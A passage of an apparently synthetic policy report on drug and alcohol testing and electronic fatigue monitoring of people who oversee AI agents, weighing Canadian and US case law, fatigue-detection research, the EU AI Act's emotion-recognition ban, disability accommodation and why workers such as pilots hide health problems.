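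| What they looked for | Alcohol | Alcohol and drugs |
| Evidence of impairment at work | Eight incidents in 15 years | No evidence of a problem, but gaps in detection |
| After a positive test | Discipline, possibly dismissal | Removal from critical duties and a medical evaluation |
| What the court had to decide | Whether the arbitration board's ruling was reasonable | Whether the tests were an unreasonable search or seizure |

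The nuclear tests are more frequent than the mill's and screen for more substances. If the two cases had been decided on intrusiveness alone, the mill would have had the better chance of winning.

The Federal Court of Appeal gave two main reasons for not following *Irving*. One was that the cases raised different legal questions. Irving's managers had written a rule themselves and threatened to punish anyone who broke it, so arbitrators had to decide whether the collective agreement gave management that power. The nuclear plants were carrying out a licence condition that a public regulator had imposed under a statute.

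The judges' other reason was that the nuclear tests covered fewer than one worker in ten, whereas arbitrators have generally rejected random tests for "all employees in a dangerous workplace". This distinction is weaker than it looks, because Irving didn't propose to test everyone either, and the Supreme Court's description of universal random testing included tests of people picked from "some portion of the workforce". A narrow programme is easier to defend, but one at the mill would still have needed evidence of an alcohol problem.

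The identity of the rule-maker and the size of the possible accident explain more. An AI company that voluntarily copied the nuclear rules would be in Irving's position. It would have to show why its own workplace needed random tests, and it could not rely on a regulator's victory to show this.

Even a regulator might have trouble extending the nuclear ruling to AI. The judges distinguished the nuclear industry from other inherently dangerous ones, such as railways and chemical plants, because a nuclear accident can do such great and lasting damage. If a chemical plant doesn't meet that standard, most AI companies probably don't either. A regulator would have its best chance if it covered only the few people who could release or lose control of a model that helps build weapons of mass destruction, and if a statute already gave it strong powers over such models.

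### Trains, guns and government secrets

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which normally needs a warrant to search someone. The Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs* explains that courts make an exception when the government has a "special need", unrelated to ordinary law enforcement, that outweighs a reduced expectation of privacy.

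The Supreme Court applied this exception in two cases in 1989. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, it upheld federal rules that required blood and urine tests for railway workers after certain accidents. *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* concerned customs employees who wanted to move into jobs that involved stopping drug smugglers, carrying a gun or handling classified material. The Customs Service told applicants in advance that they had to pass a drug test. It could not give the results to prosecutors or any other agency without the applicant's written consent.

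The Supreme Court allowed the tests for the first two kinds of customs job. It agreed in principle that the government could test people who handle sensitive information, but it suspected that the category was too broad and sent that question back to a lower court. The government did not need to suspect a particular person in either case. It also did not have to prove that the workplace already had a drug problem, though a Canadian employer would have had to.

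Later that year, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these rulings to office workers in *Mark B. Harmon, et al. v. Richard L. Thornburgh* (1989). The Department of Justice wanted to give random urine tests to people in several kinds of sensitive job, and 42 employees, nearly all of them lawyers, sued the day after it issued the plan. The court blocked the tests for criminal prosecutors as a whole and for staff with access to grand jury proceedings, but allowed them for people with top secret clearance.

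### How immediate the danger must be

The Department of Justice had argued that its lawyers' work affects public safety. The judges conceded that a lawyer's mistake may endanger the public through a chain of later events, but they found the link between misconduct and injury "considerably more attenuated" than for someone who drives a train or carries a gun. A train driver may have no chance to notice and correct a mistake, and nobody else can step in before people get hurt.

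This is the immediacy requirement, and it closely resembles the idea of a barrier. The judges looked at whether anyone, including the person who made the mistake, could still prevent the harm. A company that adds an independent check to a role therefore makes an accident less likely and weakens the legal case for testing the person in that role.

The department also argued, much more broadly, that its interest in an honest workforce would justify testing every federal employee. The judges found no support for this in the Supreme Court's rulings. They wanted a clear and direct connection between a person's duties and the misconduct the government feared. A customs officer who uses illegal drugs may be reluctant to stop drug smugglers, but an antitrust prosecutor's work has no such connection with drugs.

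The judges allowed the tests for people with top secret clearance without relying on immediate danger. Some of these people never see a top secret document, but the government gives them clearance in advance so that they can see secret material as soon as they need to. According to a Department of Justice brief in a later case, a divided appeals court extended the rule to people with secret clearance, which is one level lower.

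Under this rule, a government AI researcher with top secret clearance could face random drug tests even if several colleagues check every line of her code. But the D.C. Circuit refused to extend the rule to all confidential information, since clerks, typists and messengers also handle confidential papers. A company's "confidential" label on its model weights would therefore do little to justify testing. The case for testing would be much stronger if the government had classified the weights.

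Two other facts favoured the employees, but not enough to change the result for people with top secret clearance. They worked in ordinary offices, where colleagues can notice drug use more easily than among customs officers in the field. They could also face repeated tests in jobs they already held, whereas customs employees took one test when they applied for a new job. The judges said that either fact might decide a close case. At an AI company, the first would help an engineer much less if she answers alerts from home, where colleagues can't see her.

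Evidence of a problem can still matter in the United States when the government tests very broadly. In a later case, available on FindLaw, judges rejected random drug tests for every employee of the Forest Service's Job Corps centres, which train young people. The judges called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" because the government had not shown that staff had a serious drug problem.

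### What binds a private company

These American rulings limit the government and neither permit nor forbid testing by a private AI company. The powers of a company that writes its own policy depend mainly on employment contracts and on laws about disability, privacy and personal data. These laws differ between countries and between American states, so two engineers on the same on-call rota may have different rights if one lives in Toronto and the other in San Francisco.

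The constitutional rulings would become directly relevant if the United States or Canada required AI companies to test staff such as on-call engineers. Such a law would face the same kind of challenge as the rules in *Skinner*, which came from the Federal Railroad Administration, and the Canadian nuclear tests, which also came from a regulator.

Until then, a private company can use the rulings as an example of how careful judges think about intrusion. A company that can explain who could be hurt, how quickly, and why nobody else could prevent it will be better able to defend a test under almost any law than one that can only say the job is important.

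### Questions about health

In the Canadian nuclear case, the judges considered breath, urine and saliva samples among the least intrusive searches of the body. Section 8 protected the workers mainly because a sample reveals information about them. A medical question can reveal just as much, so an employer shouldn't assume it is harmless because it involves no physical test.

An employer that asks a doctor whether someone is fit for the job, instead of asking about the illness, learns less about that person's health. The limit on sharing customs employees' test results is also a good model, since people will be more honest if they know who may see their answers.

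How much an employer can reasonably ask also depends on the job. It makes sense to ask a responder at the start of her shift whether she feels fit to work. Asking all engineers to list their prescriptions would reveal a great deal about people whose condition has no effect on safety.

The nuclear workers also argued that the tests discriminated against people with a drug or alcohol dependence. According to BLG, this argument failed because nobody had presented evidence that the tests disproportionately affected a protected group. Better evidence might change the result in another case. The ruling leaves in place the separate duty to accommodate in human-rights statutes, so a Canadian employer that tests lawfully can still break the law in how it treats someone who fails a test.

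### The responder and the researcher

The on-call responder in the designation record can stop an AI agent before it damages another organisation's systems, but an automatic traffic limit already stops half of the runaway agents.

If she worked in Canada under a collective agreement, the company would first have to persuade an arbitrator that her workplace was dangerous. Unlike the workers at the mill and the refinery, she is safe at her desk, and the danger from her work is to people elsewhere. Arbitrators do consider public safety, so the company could still succeed, but it would have to explain how her work puts the public at risk. If it succeeded, it could test her when she showed signs of impairment, after an incident in which she was directly involved, or when she returned from treatment.

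Random tests would be much harder to justify. The company has no evidence that its responders drink on duty, and an arbitrator would want to know why it hadn't added a second automatic check instead.

An American court applying the immediacy requirement to the responder would look closely at the traffic limit. The limit works without her and sometimes intervenes before the harm, but it fails half the time, and the damage starts within minutes. If the agents could reach a hospital's live systems and their traffic had no limit, her position would be much closer to the train driver's. The result could therefore change with the agents' permissions, even if her duties stayed the same.

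The researcher has a far stronger case against testing. In ordinary weeks, her two reviewers catch almost all her errors. The D.C. Circuit found no such opportunity for others to intervene in the work of train drivers and armed agents. In Canada, an arbitrator would probably not regard her position as safety-sensitive.

Her score rises before a launch, when she and her reviewers are tired. The increase doesn't justify an alcohol or drug test, which would intrude on her privacy without detecting the lack of sleep.

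The same researcher could lose most of this protection by taking a government job that required top secret clearance. The difference makes more sense if testing is meant to protect secrets rather than prevent accidents, because no reviewer can take back what an employee has already told someone.

### Whether harm through software can be immediate

None of the rulings above involved an error that harmed people through software. They don't settle whether the responder's failure to stop an AI agent would count as an immediate danger, and lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

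The best argument that remote work would count as posing an immediate danger is that immediacy depends on time and the chance to intervene, regardless of distance. Someone who steers a driverless vehicle from another city can hit a pedestrian as quickly as a driver in the front seat. An AI agent that shuts down a hospital's systems may also cause harm before anyone but the responder can act. Courts have also accepted some delay between a mistake and the harm it causes. A Department of Justice brief lists rulings that upheld testing for nuclear plant employees and for Army civilians who service aircraft. A mechanic's mistake may not cause a crash until long afterward, and other people may have a chance to find it first.

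The best argument on the other side is that there are usually more chances to prevent harm after a software error than after a train driver's error. The agent has to get past the victim's own defences, and the hospital may have backups or could switch to paper. Much of the likely damage is also to data and property, whereas *Skinner* rested on threats to physical safety. If every harm that might follow from a software error counted as immediate, nearly every programmer would be treated like a train driver, and the immediacy requirement would no longer limit who could be tested.

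The company's control over the software strengthens this second argument. A railway can't easily redesign a train so that a drunk driver is harmless, but an AI company can often restrict what an agent can access or have it stop when nobody answers an alert. If the danger is immediate only because the company hasn't taken these steps, a court has a good reason to ask for those steps before it allows random urine tests.

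The second argument is therefore stronger for most AI roles, including the responder's as the company has described it. The first is stronger for a remote driver, and for a responder who is the last protection against an agent that could kill people within minutes. In those jobs the company may have no barrier left to add, and the person's condition matters as much as a train driver's does.

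## Limits on electronic monitoring of alertness

Breath and urine tests can't detect a lack of sleep. Electronic monitoring might, because a camera, watch or software can collect data throughout a shift without interrupting work. A test before the shift doesn't show how alert a night monitor at an AI company is at four in the morning, so the company has to measure alertness during the shift. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from drivers, sleep laboratories and ordinary offices.

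### Cameras that track eyelids

The best-known measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time a person's eyes are more than 80 percent closed. Software finds the eyes in each video frame, estimates how far the lids have dropped, and adds up the time the eyes are closed. Some versions ignore ordinary blinks.

PERCLOS works well on very tired people doing simple tasks. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) reviews an experiment in which ten adults stayed awake for 42 hours and repeatedly took a vigilance test. PERCLOS tracked their lapses of attention more closely than measures based on brain waves or blinks.

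PERCLOS is less dependable when people are only fairly tired. It didn't change in a driving-simulator study of 41 adults, some of whom had lost two or four hours of sleep. Age also matters. After 29 hours awake, drivers aged 21 to 33 closed their eyes more on a test track, but drivers aged 50 to 65 did not, even though sleep loss made the older drivers worse at keeping to their lane. Abe suggests that drowsy people may also become inattentive or distracted without starting to fall asleep. Someone on night monitoring duty could therefore look at an alert with her eyes open and fail to take it in.

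Ten people who controlled a simulated drone while awake for up to 28 hours also showed no change in PERCLOS. The camera may have been at fault, since it also failed to detect the usual increase during a standard vigilance test. Glasses, reflections and head movements can interfere with the measurement, and two devices may give different values for the same person at the same moment.

### Tests on air traffic controllers

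Air traffic controllers watch screens and step in when something goes wrong, so their work is closer to AI oversight than driving is. For *A Field Study of Work Type Influence on Air Traffic Controllers' Fatigue* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a laptop camera to film 67 working controllers in China for five minutes before and after a shift, while they played a simple letter game. The controllers' eyes were closed more after work. The researchers did not film anyone on duty, to avoid disturbing them, and did not compare the results with mistakes at work. The study therefore doesn't show whether a camera could have warned a supervisor in time.

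Pan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection*, collected data while participants worked. Thirty trainees and six senior instructors wore eye-tracking glasses and a heart monitor in a simulated remote tower, a room where controllers manage an airport from screens instead of looking out of a window. Software then classified each minute as alert or fatigued.

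The software was 83.5 percent accurate when it was trained on other minutes of the same people's work. Its accuracy fell to 59.4 percent on people who were not in its training data, and for some of them it was little better than chance. Adding about 30 minutes of data from each new person raised accuracy to 79 percent.

Even after the personal calibration, which gave the better figures, the software correctly classified 77.3 percent of alert minutes as alert. At that rate, someone who stayed alert for an eight-hour shift would set off about 109 false warnings. A company could reduce these by waiting for several warnings in a row before acting, but it would then react later to real fatigue.

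The 83.5 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks. The published scores are consistent with each other only if about a third of the minutes in the test were fatigued, but less than 6 percent of the minutes the researchers kept for analysis were. With fatigue that rare, only about one in four of the software's warnings would be correct.

The participants worked in daytime sessions of about 90 minutes, and the software learned to recognize fatigue mainly from their own ratings of how tired they felt. The researchers found that those ratings closely matched eyelid closure. But people misjudge their own impairment after weeks of short nights, which none of these participants had experienced. Pan and colleagues don't consider the system ready for a new controller without calibration, and they recommend running it in the background first, with no effect on anyone's work.

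### Watches that estimate sleep

A wearable can't record brain activity, so it usually infers sleep from signs such as stillness. This makes it good at detecting sleep but poor at detecting when someone is lying awake. Researchers check its accuracy against polysomnography, a laboratory recording that includes brain waves.

In *Performance of the Verily Study Watch for measuring sleep compared to polysomnography*, 41 adults without insomnia or sleep apnoea wore a watch for one night in a laboratory. The watch correctly identified 97 percent of their time asleep but only 70 percent of their time awake, and it overestimated their sleep by 14 minutes on average. Mouritzen, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the performance of a commercial multisensory sleep tracker*, tested a Garmin wristband on 18 adults. It identified 98 percent of their time asleep but only 28 percent of their time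 awake. *Pyjamas, Polysomnography and Professional Athletes* reports an average of around 50 percent for time awake across studies, with a range from 18 to 80 percent.

These errors are most harmful for the people an employer would most want to identify. A device may record a full night's sleep for an engineer who lies still, awake and worrying, from two until five. The results for healthy volunteers probably overstate the devices' accuracy, because people who sleep well spend little of the night awake.

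Even an accurate record of sleep would not measure alertness, because people cope so differently with a short night. A sleep-tracking watch also collects its data in the bedroom, where an employer has much less justification for monitoring people than at their desks.

### Typing and response times

Software can record keystrokes without extra equipment, and people at an AI company type for much of the day. In a laboratory study, *Age Modulates the Effects of Mental Fatigue on Typewriting* (de Jong, Jolij and colleagues, 2018), 48 people typed more slowly as a two-hour session went on.

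The same group later recorded the typing of office workers at a Dutch university for six weeks (de Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues, 2020, *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work*). They had to discard the data of 23 of their 45 volunteers, mostly because those people typed too little or used several computers. Among the remaining 22, two hours of typing in the morning barely changed their speed but raised the share of backspaces by about 1.6 percentage points. In the afternoon, people made more corrections and also slowed down by about 12 milliseconds per keystroke.

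This is real desk work, but it isn't oversight. A night monitor may type almost nothing for hours, so she would probably have been excluded from the study, as some volunteers were.

In a much larger study, *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 45,042 typing sessions from 366 newly qualified American doctors, whose watches recorded when they woke up. Typing speed peaked about seven and a half hours after waking and fell clearly below average after about 15 hours, close to the 15.8 hours in the laboratory experiments on lapses of attention.

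The pattern holds for the group but doesn't help much in judging one person on one night. The difference between the best hours and the fifteenth was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small next to the ordinary variation in each doctor's typing. Even in the fastest hours, more than 40 percent of sessions were noticeably slower than the doctor's own average. Fang and colleagues had no data on coffee, workload or whether the doctor was writing to a friend or a colleague. They found that corrections hardly changed with time awake, unlike in the office study, so researchers don't yet agree on what to measure.

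Typing may be better at detecting the grogginess that follows waking. *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard* reports that software could usually detect this state in 14 people from how long they held down each key. If the method works for more people, it could be used to check an engineer who has just answered a call at three in the morning, though her colleagues would already know that she had just woken up.

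None of these experiments involved people overseeing an AI system or tested whether the speed of someone's approvals reveals fatigue. A company that buys such software would therefore be the first to test it for this purpose, using its own staff as subjects.

### Fatigue and emotion under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act forbids some uses of the same cameras and keystroke software. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Two days later, the European Commission approved non-binding draft guidelines on the ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains.

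The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work doesn't cover fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* cites Recital 18, which lists emotions such as anger, sadness and embarrassment and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* cites an example from the guidelines, a system that detects fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents. An employer therefore doesn't need the ban's safety exception to use a drowsiness camera, as long as the camera detects only drowsiness.

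The exception is narrow. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), it doesn't cover systems that monitor general wellbeing, so AI systems that detect burnout or depression at work remain banned. A company can't avoid the ban by arguing that burnt-out engineers are a safety risk.

The ban also depends on the type of data used. Under the guidelines, a system that infers emotions from the content of written text is outside the ban because it doesn't use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban does cover inferring emotions from keystrokes. Software could therefore look for anger in the wording of a reviewer's messages, but not in how she types, without breaking this particular rule.

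Boredom is the hard case for AI oversight. An overseer who has seen only false alarms for six hours may be rested but inattentive, and a gaze tracker would probably flag her just as it flags a tired colleague. Recital 18 doesn't mention boredom, but its list of emotions isn't exhaustive. A supplier that advertises a score for "engagement" or "frustration" alongside one for drowsiness invites legal problems. A European company should have the extra scores removed from the product, because hiding them from managers wouldn't stop the system from inferring them.

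The reasons for the ban are also relevant to fatigue monitoring. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page cites the intrusiveness of emotion recognition and the imbalance of power at work, which together could lead to unfair treatment. That imbalance also weakens an employee's consent. The controllers in both Chinese studies could withdraw whenever they liked, but a monitor whose manager asks her to wear a watch has to consider her next appraisal, so her signature doesn't prove that she chose freely.

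### A reviewer who approves faster late in the shift

A system that falls outside the ban on emotion recognition can still be unlawful under privacy and personal data rules. Proportionality is a good first test. The employer needs a legitimate aim and a measure that serves it, and must then weigh the intrusion and the alternatives, much as Canadian arbitrators do with alcohol tests.

Suppose an AI developer employs ten reviewers who approve or refuse actions that AI agents propose. Early in an eight-hour shift, the reviewers spend about 40 seconds on each request, but near the end some spend only 15. The company wants software to send those reviewers' names to their manager.

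Monitoring alertness has a legitimate aim, since a reviewer who has stopped reading could let an agent damage someone's computers. It is much less clear that an alarm for reviewers who speed up would serve that aim. Tired people in the experiments usually became slower, so the alarm would miss many of them. Some of the people it flagged might be approving requests without reading them, while others might have easier requests in the evening or recognise a kind of request they have already seen thirty times. De Jong and colleagues found that office workers favoured speed over accuracy on Mondays and Fridays, with no sign that fatigue built up over the week. A manager who received an alert would know that a reviewer's pace had changed, but not why.

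The company can learn more by measuring how many errors the team catches in the queue. Over a month, it could plant 80 known errors among the requests in the first two hours of shifts and another 80 in the last two. Suppose, as an invented example, that the team catches 60 of the early errors and 36 of the late ones, so its catch rate falls from 75 to 45 percent. A drop of that size would be very unlikely by chance, and it would justify shorter shifts or a change of task after a few hours.

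The same data would be very weak evidence about any one reviewer. Each of the ten would see only eight of the late errors, and a reviewer who catches 45 percent on average could easily catch anywhere from one to six of them by chance. Naming individuals would therefore be less reliable as well as more intrusive.

Team figures protect individuals only if the team is large enough. When one person covers the night shift, the shift's average is her own record. The company can combine data from several people over several weeks before anyone sees the results, and refuse to report on groups smaller than, say, five.

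The various records also differ in what they could reveal about health, and in how easily a manager could turn them to another purpose:

| Record | What it could reveal about health | Other uses a manager might find |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelid camera | A sleep disorder, or a medicine that causes drowsiness | Time spent away from the screen |
| Sleep tracker | Insomnia, illness, or nights spent caring for someone | Judging how people spend their evenings |
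| One person's typing | Changes in movement or concentration | Ranking people by output |
| One person's approval times | A gradual decline, or a sudden change after new treatment | Setting targets for approvals per hour |
| A large team's catch rate by hour | Almost nothing about anyone | Deciding how many reviewers to employ |

Acien, Morales and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population*, treat typing as a possible medical measurement and note that mental fatigue can precede or mask early signs of serious illness. Some of them work for a company in this field, so they have an interest in the method's success. Still, an employer that stores years of keystroke timings may hold evidence of a disease before the employee has seen a doctor.

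On these facts, sending names to managers fails the test because the signal is ambiguous and the company hasn't yet tried the less intrusive measure. The company can start with the team figures and change the work for everyone, for example by rotating reviewers every two hours or requiring two approvals for the riskiest requests.

If late-shift performance stays poor after that, the software could send the reviewer a private prompt. Some evidence supports giving people their own results. In a study Abe describes, truck drivers who received feedback on their driving and alertness drove better at night and slept longer on their days off. A private prompt keeps most of that benefit, and a false alarm takes a few seconds of the reviewer's time instead of a conversation with her manager.

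### Whether monitoring is gentler than a bodily test

Supporters of electronic monitoring can fairly argue that it doesn't require anyone to give a sample, and that a camera responds to fatigue and might give a warning before an accident. For a remote driver, a drowsiness camera would be much more closely related to safety than random urine tests.

One objection to camera monitoring is that it lasts much longer than a test. Under the Canadian nuclear rules, a worker would take a random test about once every four years. Over the same period, a camera would record about 7,000 hours of someone who works 220 eight-hour shifts a year. Much of the recording would have nothing to do with safety, such as how often she yawns, looks out of the window or leaves her desk. The judges in the Canadian nuclear case protected samples mainly because of the personal information they contain, and by that standard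 the video could be more intrusive than a saliva sample.

Drug testing also has safeguards that monitoring software usually lacks, such as a medical review officer who looks for legitimate explanations before the employer sees a positive result. A dashboard can show a manager a fatigue score immediately, before anyone has checked whether something else, such as new glasses, affected it.

The worry about productivity is the strongest part of the reply, because typing speed and approvals per hour measure output, whatever the company calls them. A manager under pressure before a launch will be tempted to look at them, even if the company promised in good faith that they were for safety. Reviewers would also soon adapt. If the software flags anyone who approves in under 20 seconds, a bored reviewer can open the request, wait 20 seconds and approve it unread. The company would then have lost reviewers'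 trust and could no longer use approval times to judge their alertness.

Researchers have found ways to collect less data. The software in the Dutch office study recorded when people pressed a key but not which key, except for backspace. The phone study stored no words and rounded times to the nearest half-hour. An AI company could process video on the reviewer's own computer and delete it within minutes. It has to keep approval records, though, because investigators will need them after an accident to find out who allowed what. The company therefore has to restrict who may look at these records and for what purpose, keep them out of decisions about pay and promotion, and log every time a manager opens them.

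For most AI roles, continuously monitoring individuals is more intrusive than testing them. A breath test on reasonable grounds takes a few minutes, while a camera watches people the whole time they work, even when there is no reason to suspect impairment. Cameras are easiest to justify for remote drivers, because their inattention could kill someone within seconds and most of the research concerns driving.

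A lone night monitor usually doesn't need a device that measures her alertness. The company can ask her to press a button every 20 minutes, at slightly irregular times, and pass her alerts to a colleague if she doesn't respond. The button won't measure how tired she is, and she might press it without thinking. But the company will find out within about 20 minutes if she has fallen asleep or collapsed, and it only has to record whether she pressed the button.

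## Responding to a concern and keeping the list of roles up to date

When a night monitor at an AI company misses a required button press or gives muddled answers at a handover, her colleagues have to act within minutes. They may not know whether she is drunk, ill, exhausted or upset, but the cause doesn't change what they should do first. How they treat her will affect later cases, because people who see a colleague humiliated will hide their own problems.

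### What to do when someone may be unfit

A company can combine the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's rules for nuclear sites with the Canadian Human Rights Commission's guide to substance dependence:

1. Hand the task to a relief, who takes over the open alerts and running agents before anyone discusses what is wrong.
2. Ask a second person to check the signs.
3. Talk to the monitor in private. Describe what people noticed and ask how she is, without suggesting a diagnosis.
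4. Refer her to a health professional if she needs one. Nuclear plants must offer a confidential assistance programme, which workers can also approach on their own.
5. If she has taken a drug test, wait for the medical review officer to examine any positive result.
6. Decide which duties she can do for now.
7. Plan her return with her.

Many cases will end at the third step, when the monitor goes home to sleep. If the concern was mistaken, the company has lost an hour of the relief's time, and the monitor shouldn't lose any pay.

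The manager should record the time, the signs and who took over. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission expects plants to look for patterns in such records. For example, five muddled handovers in a month on the same shift suggest a problem with the shift, though any one of them may mean little.

### The duty to inquire

The Canadian Human Rights Commission uses the term "duty to inquire" for an employer's duty to discuss accommodation before disciplining someone who may have a substance dependence. A positive alcohol or drug test also triggers this duty.

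Employees normally have to tell their employer what help they need, but people with a dependence may not recognise it, or may fear for their jobs, so the employer has to raise the subject. One conversation may not be enough. The employee can bring a union representative, and the manager should ask only about matters relevant to accommodation, such as whether the employee has seen a doctor.

If the employee doesn't disclose a disability, the manager should explain the consequences of her behaviour and deal with it under the company's ordinary rules. If she later gives an explanation that involves a disability, the employer must reconsider its approach, including any discipline it has already imposed.

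A manager is rarely entitled to know an employee's diagnosis and isn't entitled to details of her treatment. He may learn whether she needs accommodation, what she can't do, how treatment will affect her schedule, and what her prognosis is. She decides whether her doctor may release medical information, but if she refuses to cooperate, the employer may be unable to accommodate her. Her colleagues usually need to know only that someone else is covering her shift.

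### Accommodation and return to work

The duty to accommodate requires an employer to adjust the work of a person with a disability, up to the point of undue hardship. AI companies can often do this more easily than airlines. A pilot who can't fly can't do most of the job, whereas Mara could still do nearly all of hers if a colleague approved her launches until she recovered. A night monitor could move to the day shift, where other people watch the same alerts.

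The Canadian Human Rights Commission advises employers to put the plan in writing and have everyone sign it. The plan should set out the person's hours, duties and restrictions, name a contact for questions, and describe what changes would require new medical information. She can't insist on her preferred arrangement if another reasonable one would work.

For a safety-sensitive role, the employer and employee may also sign a return-to-work agreement that includes alcohol or drug tests. The tests make sense after treatment for substance dependence, but not for someone recovering from exhaustion, who might instead start with day shifts and a second approver, then go back on call after a few weeks without problems.

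People with a dependence often relapse, and the employer may have to accommodate more than one. Some employers use "last chance" agreements, but the Commission warns that signing one doesn't end the duty to accommodate.

An employer can claim undue hardship only because of cost or risks to health or safety, and it needs evidence for either. The cost would usually have to threaten the organisation's finances or change what it does. For a safety claim, the employer must consider who is at risk, how great the risk is, and whether the person could move to another post. The designation record already covers the first two points. A large AI company could hardly claim that a few hours of a second approver's time is undue hardship, but a start-up with three engineers might be able to.

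### Dismissal after an undisclosed dependence

Ian Stewart drove a loader at an Alberta mine run by Elk Valley Coal. Mondaq's *An important decision on the implementation of drug and alcohol policies* explains that the company required employees to disclose any dependence before a drug-related incident, and offered treatment to those who did. It would dismiss anyone who didn't disclose a dependence, was involved in an incident and then tested positive.

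Koshan (2017), in *“Majoritarian Blind Spot”?*, reports that Ian Stewart tested positive for cocaine after a minor accident and admitted taking it off duty a couple of days earlier. His employer dismissed him. Nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada decided the case, *Brent Bish on behalf of Ian Stewart v. Elk Valley Coal Corporation*, on 15 June 2017.

The judges divided three ways, according to the law firm Stewart McKelvey. Six thought a human-rights tribunal had reasonably concluded that Stewart's addiction was not a factor in his dismissal, so the company had no discrimination to justify. Justices Moldaver and Wagner disagreed with that conclusion but accepted the tribunal's finding that anything short of dismissal would have been undue hardship. Justice Gascon dissented because he thought the company had discriminated and had not shown undue hardship.

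Harmer, Boshyk and colleagues point out that the dismissal letter clearly gave the breach of policy, not the addiction, as the reason. The company also invited Stewart to reapply after a rehabilitation programme and offered to pay part of its cost.

The majority's distinction between an addiction and a failure to disclose it is hard to apply to someone who can't admit he has a problem. *Stewart v Elk Valley Coal Corp. Summary* (bakerlaw, 2017) raises the concern that the ruling could have a chilling effect on people with addictions. The threat of dismissal may persuade some people to seek treatment before they hurt anyone, but it also gives a worker who has just had an accident a strong reason to hide the cause.

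An AI company should therefore copy the offer of treatment but not the automatic dismissal. After an agent has attacked someone's servers, investigators need the engineer to tell them honestly what she did and what state she was in. The ruling also might not protect an employer that dismissed her, because the majority decided only that the tribunal's conclusion about Stewart was reasonable. Another tribunal could find that dependence played a part in a different dismissal.

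### Why people hide health problems

Pilots have a reason to hide an illness, because they can lose their medical certificate and with it the right to fly. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* compares internet surveys of 3,765 pilots in the United States and 1,405 in Canada. Fifty-six percent of the American pilots had avoided health care in some way because they feared losing their flying status. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the figure was 66 percent among civilians who flew for pay and 44 percent among those who didn't.

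In *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, 72 percent of pilots reported avoiding health care. About 43 percent had withheld information at a medical screening, 34 percent had flown with a new symptom they thought needed a doctor's attention, and 11 percent had taken a prescription medicine without disclosing it.

These figures don't show how many pilots flew while unfit. The civilian surveys didn't use random samples, so pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The figures for avoiding health care also include asking for informal medical advice, which may be harmless; 55.5 percent of the military pilots had done this. Fear of losing income could explain the gap between paid and unpaid pilots, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

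Concealment sometimes contributes to deaths. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that unreported health problems played a part in at least 5 percent of fatal accidents in 2015 in American general aviation, which excludes airlines. *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety* suggests that fear can also make the illness worse, since pilots may put off getting help until the problem is severe.

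Many countries have responded by requiring doctors to notify the authorities about unfit pilots. This should catch some pilots who would never report themselves, but a pilot who knows his doctor must report him may avoid the doctor.

Another approach is to protect the careers of people who come forward. In a survey of 1,220 pilots, *Mental health of airline pilots in France* found that 28 percent didn't want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. Fifty-four percent said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers wouldn't suffer. Fewer might actually do so, and the other 46 percent didn't commit to reporting even with the guarantee. Career protection also won't help people who don't think they are ill, and *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* describes a culture of self-reliance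 in which pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'.

An AI company can promise to protect an unfit engineer's pay and seniority and to give her a way back to launching agents alone, though it can't promise that she will keep doing that task in the meantime. If people on the rota earn extra pay, they should keep it for a few months after they ask for a break. The engineer should also be able to get advice from someone who has no say in her promotion.

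### A pilot who complained about safety

Employees also have reason to hide problems if managers use health checks against critics. In November 2015 Karlene Petitt, a first officer at Delta Air Lines, emailed her superiors to raise safety concerns and ask for a meeting. Six days later Jim Graham, a senior manager of flight operations, suggested using section 15 of the pilots' contract, which let the airline order a psychiatric evaluation.

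According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020), Petitt gave Graham and another executive a 43-page report on safety culture in January 2016 that raised concerns about pilot fatigue and training. In March, an equal-opportunity manager interviewed Petitt for about three hours and reported concerns about what she had said. Graham then ordered the evaluation, and Delta took Petitt off flying.

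The company's doctor had recommended the evaluation without any contact with Petitt. A company official named Puckett sent the psychiatrist some of Petitt's writings on safety and, with a chief pilot, spent a day briefing him. The psychiatrist diagnosed bipolar disorder and told Puckett and the chief pilot of the diagnosis about six weeks before the company's doctor received the report. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic found no psychiatric disorder. Puckett then helped draft the psychiatrist's letters to them about choosing a neutral third doctor. That doctor found Petitt fit to fly, but she had lost 22 months of flying.

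Delta argued that it could not ignore its doctor's recommendation, and cited the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. The judge agreed that psychiatric evaluations are valuable when airlines use them properly. But no witness had questioned Petitt's flying, and Graham admitted that such evaluations normally follow a problem in a pilot's performance or training. The judge found that the interview was a strong factor in the referral but that Petitt's safety complaints were a factor too. Delta could have won only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have referred her even without the complaints.

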